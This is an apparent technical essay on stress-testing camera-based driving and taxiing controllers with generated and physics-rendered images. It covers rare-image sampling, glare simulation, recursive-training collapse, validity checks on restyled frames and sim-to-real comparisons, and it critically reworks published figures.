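Rare digits caused nearly four times as many faults as ordinary ones. The effect was weaker on the runway and absent on the road. The quality of the generator may be one reason. By the coverage formula from the audits, a perfect generator would score about 97 per cent, and the road generator scored 27 per cent. The tests covered every three-way combination of that generator's latent intervals, but the generator had no close match for most of the real road images.

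The fault counts should also be treated with some caution. If two networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so this method misses the error. A disagreement over a single image may also do no harm in a closed loop.

The same combinatorial idea works with named conditions. If ten conditions, such as rain, low sun and a dirty lens, can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones include every present-or-absent setting of any three conditions. With a conditional generator, an engineer could run thousands of simulations for each of the 12.

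### Rarity according to another network

Samplers that steer by the generator's own density have an obvious limit. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, write the set of images that such a sampler looks for as

$$\{\, x \in \mathcal{M}_\theta \;:\; p_\theta(x) < \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the generator's density, $\mathcal{M}_\theta$ is its support and ε is a small threshold. Every image in the set is one the generator can already draw. If it learned from 10,000 pictures of a sunny afternoon, its rarest images will be odd pictures of a sunny afternoon.

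Park and Um's answer is to take the sense of rarity from a separate network. They use DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million varied pictures. Earlier research had found that an encoder like this responds more strongly to small changes in common images than in rare ones. If $J$ is the matrix of these responses and $\sigma_i$ are its singular values, the score is

$$\sum_i \log \sigma_i(J).$$

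A low score indicates a rare image. The sampler steers each image towards a lower score as it removes noise, but not during the first fifth of the process, because the early estimates are too blurry for the encoder. An approximation that uses only about ten singular values keeps the computation manageable.

On ImageNet, Park and Um's sampler raised recall of rare images from 0.51 with ordinary sampling to 0.68, while the sampler of Sehwag and colleagues gave 0.48. The comparison favours Park and Um's sampler because they chose the rare reference images with the same score that guides it. On a set of faces, one older sampler had higher recall than theirs (0.84 against 0.65), but it had lower coverage (0.49 against 0.98) and its images were less realistic. Coverage is probably the better measure here, since poor images can inflate recall.

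I think this only partly overcomes the objection, because of what the encoder contributes.

The encoder only steers the image towards "rarer", and the generator still has to produce it. With the sunny-afternoon generator, each adjustment would move the image away from the familiar, and the next denoising step would move it back. Park and Um tested generators trained on large, varied collections that already contained unusual subjects. Their results are therefore good evidence that the method can remedy missing weight, but not that it can remedy missing support.

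The images that the encoder rates as rare may also not be the ones a safety test needs. Among the small photographs in CIFAR-10, it rated ostriches and stealth aircraft as rare. Photographers often shoot sunsets, so an encoder trained on web images might well rate a low sun as common. Like the feature networks used in audits, it could also miss a row of dead pixels.

### Collecting glare on purpose

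When the training data lack a condition, the direct remedy is to record it. Suppose a team wants 200 clips with glare. If glare appears in 0.5 per cent of random clips, the team would need 40,000 of them. If it drives only towards a low sun, and glare then appears in 20 per cent of clips, it would need 1,000.

The number of separate drives matters here too. If there are $m$ glare clips per drive and any two from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, then $n$ clips are worth about

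$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, 200 glare clips from ten drives are worth about 12, and 200 from fifty drives are worth about 59. The 1,000 clips might take only a few hours to record, but it is better to spread those hours over many days, roads and cameras.

Adding the clips also makes glare more common in the training data. If the team mixes them with 10,000 random clips, 50 of which show glare, the share of glare rises from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent. A generator that reproduces this mixture produces glare about 4.5 times too often. This helps testers find failures, but when they estimate the failure rate, they have to count each glare run as about 0.22 of an ordinary one. Making glare a labelled input avoids the problem, since the tester then sets its frequency separately.

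Collecting targeted data works for known gaps. For example, training a world model on accident videos enabled it to generate collisions. But developers can't target a condition that nobody suspects, such as the aircraft's own shadow in Fremont and colleagues' tests.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

The recordings themselves give some idea of how much is still missing. Suppose annotators list the unusual conditions in 5,000 random drives, and 15 of these conditions occur in one drive only. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next drive shows a new condition at

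$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{15}{5{,}000} = 0.3\%,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of conditions seen once and $N$ the number of drives.

Any one of the 5,000 drives, compared with the other 4,999, shows something new only if it contains one of the 15 conditions that occur in no other drive. About 15 drives do, or slightly fewer if one drive contains two such conditions. If the next drive is of the same kind, the chance that it shows something new should also be about 15 in 5,000. A fleet that makes 1,000 drives a day would therefore at first meet about three such drives daily.

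With only 15 conditions, chance alone could move the estimate to anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. It matters more that the drives are independent and come from the same mixture as future service, so an estimate from summer recordings does not apply to winter. Targeted collection breaks the assumption of a shared mixture. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 drives were deliberate low-sun drives and contained ten of the 15 conditions, although low sun makes up only 2.5 per cent of real driving. The estimate is then 10/500, or 2 per cent, for low-sun drives and 5/4,500, or 0.11 per cent, for the rest. Weighting these by each group's share of real driving gives 0.16 per cent, about half the original estimate.

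The estimate also depends on what counts as a condition. An annotator who separates glare on wet tarmac from glare on dry tarmac will find more conditions that occur only once, and so get a higher estimate. The list omits any fault that no annotator notices. The estimate also covers both harmless and dangerous new conditions, so it gives the probability of meeting something new, not the probability of a crash.

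### Training on generated images

It is tempting to skip the drives and fill the gap with generated glare. That can go wrong if developers repeatedly train new generators on the output of old ones. Suppose each generator draws glare at 80 per cent of the frequency in its training data. With no new recordings, glare falls to 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, of its true frequency after six rounds. If a share $f$ of each training set consists of fresh random recordings, the frequency of glare in the training data settles at

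$$\frac{f}{1-0.8\,(1-f)}$$

of its true value, which is 83 per cent when half the data are fresh and 36 per cent when a tenth are.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found a loss that is harder to notice. They trained generators on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20 per cent. Each new generator learned from 72 fresh images and 56 from the previous generator, with random noise added to the latent codes of those 56. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags, those it recognised most confidently, had fallen to 57.4 per cent of their original share.

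Two opposite changes kept the total steady. In each round, the noise turned some T-shirts into vague bags, which added 2.3 percentage points to the bag count among the recycled images. It also blurred typical bags into less typical ones, which reduced the typical bags' share by 3.7 points. Without the noise, typical bags kept 81.9 per cent of their share. An engineer who only counted images labelled "glare" could similarly miss sharp glare giving way to general haze.

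Fresh data helped a good deal. Zhang and colleagues counted a six-round series as a failure if the typical bags ended below half their original share. With the noise, 35 per cent of series failed at 72 fresh images per round, and 8 per cent failed at 112.

These experiments used tiny training sets and a single pair of clothing items, so the percentages won't carry over to road video. Random losses shrink as datasets grow, whereas a consistent bias like the 80 per cent above does not. Engineers can still take two easy precautions. They can keep the original glare recordings in every training set, and they can compare each new generator with those recordings instead of with its predecessor's images.

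## Combining generators with physics-based rendering

Physics-based rendering computes each image from explicit models of the scene, the light and the camera, so an engineer can use it to produce glare that is missing from the recordings. If the engineer sets the sun five degrees above the horizon and straight ahead, the renderer produces low-sun images even if nobody has photographed that road at that hour. It also produces some effects that nobody specified, such as the aircraft's shadow in the runway tests.

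A renderer shows only what someone has modelled. The team testing Boeing's network had to write a plug-in to put a tyre mark on the runway. A generator trained on photographs can supply the cracks, stains and worn paint that few people would model by hand.

Developers combine image generators with physics-based rendering in three main ways. They can train the generator on both real and rendered images. They can use a simulator for geometry and motion and a generator to restyle each frame. They can also apply a physical model of glare or a sensor fault to the generated frames.

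### Training on rendered images

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) trained a world model on about 4 million clips of real driving without detailed action labels, 85,000 real clips with recorded actions, and 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator. The simulator supplied dangerous driving that human recordings rarely contain, in some runs by setting the car's steering and speed at random.

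The simulated clips were only about 2 per cent of the total, but they made the generated videos follow the requested path more closely. On 540 real scenes, the error between the requested path and the path in the generated video was 1.18 without the simulated clips and 0.86 with them. Real videos scored 0.58, so the clips removed about half of the error above that level.

Those paths came from careful human drivers. Dangerous paths had no matching real video, so the team asked people which model's video looked more realistic and followed the path better. People preferred ReSim's, but a viewer can't reliably tell whether a car would have cleared a lorry by half a metre.

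The model was also used to choose between two controllers in 300 scenes where one failed and the other succeeded. The driving score was 69.7 without the simulated clips and 74.1 with them, while perfect choices would have given 94.2. The network that scored the videos was trained on CARLA's penalties. A hazard that CARLA lacks would therefore be missing from both the simulated clips and the scoring network's training.

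Rendered training images can show a generator actions and conditions that nobody recorded. But the generator may learn to associate them with the simulator's look and, for example, generate glare only on roads that resemble CARLA's. The better steering on real scenes is evidence against this, though it doesn't show that collisions or glare transfer to real scenes equally well.

### Restyling the simulator's images

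A simulator can also compute the vehicle's motion and render a plain image, which a generator then makes look real. The simulator detects when the controller steers off the road, whatever the generated image shows. This avoids a serious fault of video world models, which can make a collision disappear.

*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Cosmos Transfer 2.5 model restyles recorded simulator runs. For each frame, the model receives a map that labels the objects, an outline drawing and a blurred copy, weighted 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. These inputs preserve the layout and motion while the model redraws the textures and lighting, so the recorded actions still match the images.

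That suits a robot that has to learn to navigate a warehouse in any light, but it is a poor choice for an engineer who has rendered a low sun on purpose. The model could well replace the glare with ordinary daylight, because the object map contains no lighting information and the blurred copy, which shows brightness best, has the smallest weight. The engineer should check that the glare is still there after the restyling, or add it then.

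Another difficulty is that errors build up in long runs, when Cosmos Transfer 2.5 extends a video 93 frames at a time, although they accumulate more slowly than in the previous version (*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, 2025). A controller that fails late in a run may be reacting to these errors.

### A diffusion model inside a driving simulator

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested four lane-keeping networks on restyled images from the Udacity driving simulator. They compared three restyling methods. Instruction-editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "add trees". Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a second step that lightly reworks the whole image, guided by its outlines.

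The diffusion models needed between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, so Baresi and colleagues trained a small, fast GAN to imitate each method in each condition. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes, or 2 per cent. (That leaves out the preparation. Training 36 such networks took more than 150 hours on graphics processors.)

Testing four controllers under nine conditions with three methods took 108 runs. These runs produced 600 failures (collisions or lane departures), compared with 31 under the simulator's built-in conditions.

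| Method | Images that passed the validity check | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 52% | 36 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 99% | 36 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 88% | 36 | 92 |

The paper describes this as 20 times as many failures, which probably overstates the advantage. The simulator offers only different times of day and three kinds of weather, so the 31 failures probably came from far fewer than 108 runs. If there were 20 runs, for example, the rates would be 1.6 and 5.6 failures per run, a ratio of less than four.

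Of the three methods, instruction-editing produced the most invalid images, and people rated it the least realistic. It also accounted for more than two-thirds of the failures. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism may have misled the controllers. Some of the 411 failures are therefore probably false alarms.

The other evidence is stronger. The controllers failed even in mild conditions such as a sunny afternoon, and on stretches of track where they had not failed in the simulator's own conditions. Training them further on a mixture of original and restyled images reduced their failures in the simulator's own conditions by 35 per cent on average. This improvement would be hard to explain if the restyled images had contained only artefacts.

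Renderers also have blind spots. The Udacity simulator has no dust storms, so no search over its settings can find a failure that occurs in one. The simulator has no learned parts, and this support is missing because nobody built dust storms into it.

The restyled images also have gaps. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road would require different steering. Their list of 52 conditions includes sunset and dawn but not glare. Inpainting reaches 99 per cent validity because it leaves the road unchanged, so it can't add shadows or stray lines to the road surface, and the taxiing controllers failed on features like these.

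### Images that change the road

Suppose the simulated road is straight, but the restyled image shows it bending left. The controller steers left, as it should for that image, so the simulated car leaves the road and the test records a failure.

To prevent this, Baresi and colleagues used another network to mark the road in the original and restyled images, and rejected any pair whose similarity score was below 0.9. They then showed people 108 pairs, half of which had passed. The participants reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs, including 51 that had passed, and judged that three of those 51 showed different roads.

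The paper reports this as a 3 per cent error because it divides by all 87 pairs. A tester needs the share among the images that passed, which is three in 51, or 6 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 1 to 16 per cent). At that rate, about 120 of the 2,000 images in a run would show the wrong road, probably many of them in a row. The survey covered images from the diffusion models, and the rate for their fast imitators may differ.

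The check also rejected many good images. Of the 36 rejected pairs with a clear verdict, people thought 16 showed the same road. Besides wasting time, these rejections could create a blind spot, because the images most likely to confuse a controller are also likely to confuse another network. If glare washes out half of the road, for example, the marking network may no longer find the road, and the check will discard the image as invalid.

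A check that compares only shapes misses other errors, such as changes in colour. In a trial in CARLA, restyled images led a stronger driving system to run 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, though it had done neither with the original images. The check ensured that traffic lights kept their shape but didn't compare their colours, so it could have passed an image in which restyling had turned a red light green. A tester would have to look at the 25 cases before blaming the driving system.

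### New objects in recorded streets

*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 47 recorded scenes of real streets instead of using a simulator's. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from nearby viewpoints. Other models use a text prompt to create a new object, such as a white car, and choose its size and path. The inserted object often doesn't match its surroundings, and views away from the recorded route are blurry, so a video model repairs each frame before the controller receives it. *Cam2Sim* (2026) similarly turns recordings into CARLA scenarios with reconstructed camera views.

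The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types, modelled on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. Each of the four driving networks tested crashed in 85.0 to 87.6 per cent of them. With 300 scenarios, each rate is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the crash rates barely distinguish the networks. The rates may be this high because the controllers handle emergencies very poorly, or because a language model sent a car down a path that no driver could avoid.

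Li and colleagues compared generated images with real ones, though not in a closed loop. The networks planned a path from each, and the plans were similar. After three seconds, the average error of one network was 1.16 metres with real images and 1.22 with generated ones. For another, the planned path led to a collision in 0.11 per cent of cases with real images and in none with generated ones. Li and colleagues count comparable or lower collision rates as a good result. In a safety test, however, a lower rate with generated images understates the risk, although the difference here is tiny.

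The video model used in the repair step learned to turn blurred and mismatched frames into clean ones. If an engineer simulated a dirty or fogged lens before the repair, the model would probably remove the dirt or fog that the test was meant to include.

### Computing glare from a model of the lens

Engineers can add dead pixels and many other camera faults to an image after generating it. Glare is much harder to add, and engineers may be tempted to paste a picture of it over the sun.

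Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, explain why that gives the wrong answer. Glare is light that the lens has spread from its source to other parts of the image. A point of light becomes a pattern

$$P = \left|\mathcal{F}\!\left(a\,e^{i\phi}\right)\right|^2,$$

where $a$ describes the shape of the lens opening and any dust or scratches, φ describes the optical errors of the lens, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The camera's image is the scene with every point replaced by this pattern, scaled to the point's brightness. The calculation therefore needs the true brightness of the source, which an ordinary image doesn't contain.

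Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 1, the road behind has 3 and a headlamp has 100,000, but the image file can store nothing above 255. The lens scatters 0.1 per cent of the lamp's brightness over the pedestrian and the road. That adds 100 to both, giving 101 and 103, and the outline almost vanishes. If the scattering is simulated from the stored image, the lamp's brightness is only 255, so the scattering adds about 0.3 and the pedestrian stays clearly visible. A generated frame normally has the same limit, so the engineer has to supply the brightness of the sun or lamp separately.

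Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by rendering the scene's light before it reaches the camera. They render each of 2,000 scenes four times, once each with light from the sky, headlights, streetlights and other lamps. Because light adds up, a weighted sum of the four renderings gives any mixture from noon to midnight without new rendering. In their simulated night pictures, a longer exposure makes a cyclist and a motorcyclist easier to see until glare from the headlights behind them hides much of both. Glare spreads very similarly in photographs from a real phone camera.

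This model covers light scattered by dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, but not the reflections between lens surfaces that cause flare. Liu and colleagues put the brightness of these reflections at typically less than a ten-thousandth of the source's. At night a lamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark parts of the scene, so a reflection could still be up to ten times as bright as those parts.

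*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) fits a simpler formula to pictures from several real cameras, because glare varies with the lens and camera body. The formula assumes a lens hood that blocks all light from outside the picture, so a sun just above the frame would cause no glare in this model, though it might on a real car.

### Rendering as the reference

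The physics-based renderer is largely the safer standard for position and motion, because its rules are explicit and it doesn't add content that the scene doesn't specify. The evidence is mixed on whether it is also safer for appearance.

In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a controller trained on real images drove a simulated copy of a miniature track. It strayed from the route by an average of 28.0 centimetres with plain rendered images, and 13.1 centimetres when those images were translated to look like the real camera's. The plain renderings may have exaggerated the controller's errors.

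The team picked this translator out of three because it gave the smallest error, which is reasonable for their purpose of making training data. A tester should instead pick the translator whose error comes closest to the error on the real track, or the test will favour images that understate the real error. The training method is also a concern because it randomly changed the brightness and colours of the simulated images. If the real target image stayed the same, the translator learned to undo such changes, and it might undo glare as well.

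*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) compared generated and rendered images in a robot simulator while keeping the physics and starting states fixed. Across six versions of a controller, the best result was 27 successes in 32 attempts with images from a newer Cosmos model and 24 with rendered images. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't measure which images better predict performance on a real robot.

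*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measurement (what the sensors record, how the software behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe), and only three used all four. Researchers can't tell whether a more realistic image makes a test's verdict more accurate unless they follow an error through to the outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the same tests in simulation and in reality and report every combination of pass and fail across the two.

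### From the simulator to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a small but informative early experiment of this kind, which used a detailed simulated copy of a test site in California. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross and then hesitates. The team simulated 1,294 variations, of which 2 per cent were unsafe, and repeated seven on the real site with a pedestrian dummy.

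| Verdict in simulation | Real runs | Same verdict in reality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 24 to 91% |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 68 to 99.8% |

One of the unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. Only one run judged safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, and it was a near miss. The pedestrian had stayed at least 5.85 metres from the centre of the car in simulation, but on the track the distance fell to 1.94 metres.

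The 93.3 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because 1,268 of the 1,294 variations were safe in simulation and only 26 were unsafe. If the track percentages held for all of them, about 85 of the 1,268 would be unsafe in reality, compared with about 16 of the 26. Most of the variations that were unsafe in reality would then have passed in simulation. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 safe runs used variations that Fremont and colleagues had chosen for being close to failure, and the five runs with a comfortable margin all stayed safe.

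The experiment provides little evidence about camera images. The car detected obstacles with lidar, and Fremont and colleagues attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to a perception failure. They concluded that their simulation was useful for finding tests worth running but wasn't accurate enough on its own to give guarantees about the real car.

### When two image sources agree

If a controller fails at the same bend with both rendered and generated images, a quirk of one image source is unlikely to be the cause, which is a good reason to test for the failure on a track. Passing with both is much weaker evidence about the controller, because both image sources may lack the condition that would make it fail.

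In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping networks in two simulators and multiplied the two failure probabilities, so that only failures in both would count. The combined result predicted failures better than either simulator alone in four of six cases. They checked the predictions against a third simulator, a digital copy of a small model car, not against the car itself.

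Multiplying the failure rates from the two simulators removes false alarms, but it can also remove real failures. If glare makes the controller fail in 40 per cent of runs in one simulator and the other can't draw glare, the product is zero. Someone looking for dangers should follow up a failure in either simulator.

Biagiola and colleagues also deliberately left the same details out of both simulators. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same plain road with clean markings on a flat green surface. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that tests with the same modelling errors aren't independent evidence, and that agreement between simulators doesn't show that either matches reality.

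Engineers can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many failures remain, but a shared omission spoils the estimate. Suppose a search with rendered images finds 30 kinds of failure, a search with generated images finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The second search found half of what the first did. If it finds half of everything, its 20 kinds imply a total of

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{15} = 40.$$

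The two lists contain 35 different kinds, so about five are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked fish appear in a second catch.

The method assumes that the searches are independent and that either could find any failure. Restyled images break the first assumption because they inherit their roads and traffic from the simulator. If 19 kinds of failure were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 32, of which the searches had found 31, and the testing would look almost complete. If neither source can show a row of dead pixels, the failures those pixels cause will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.
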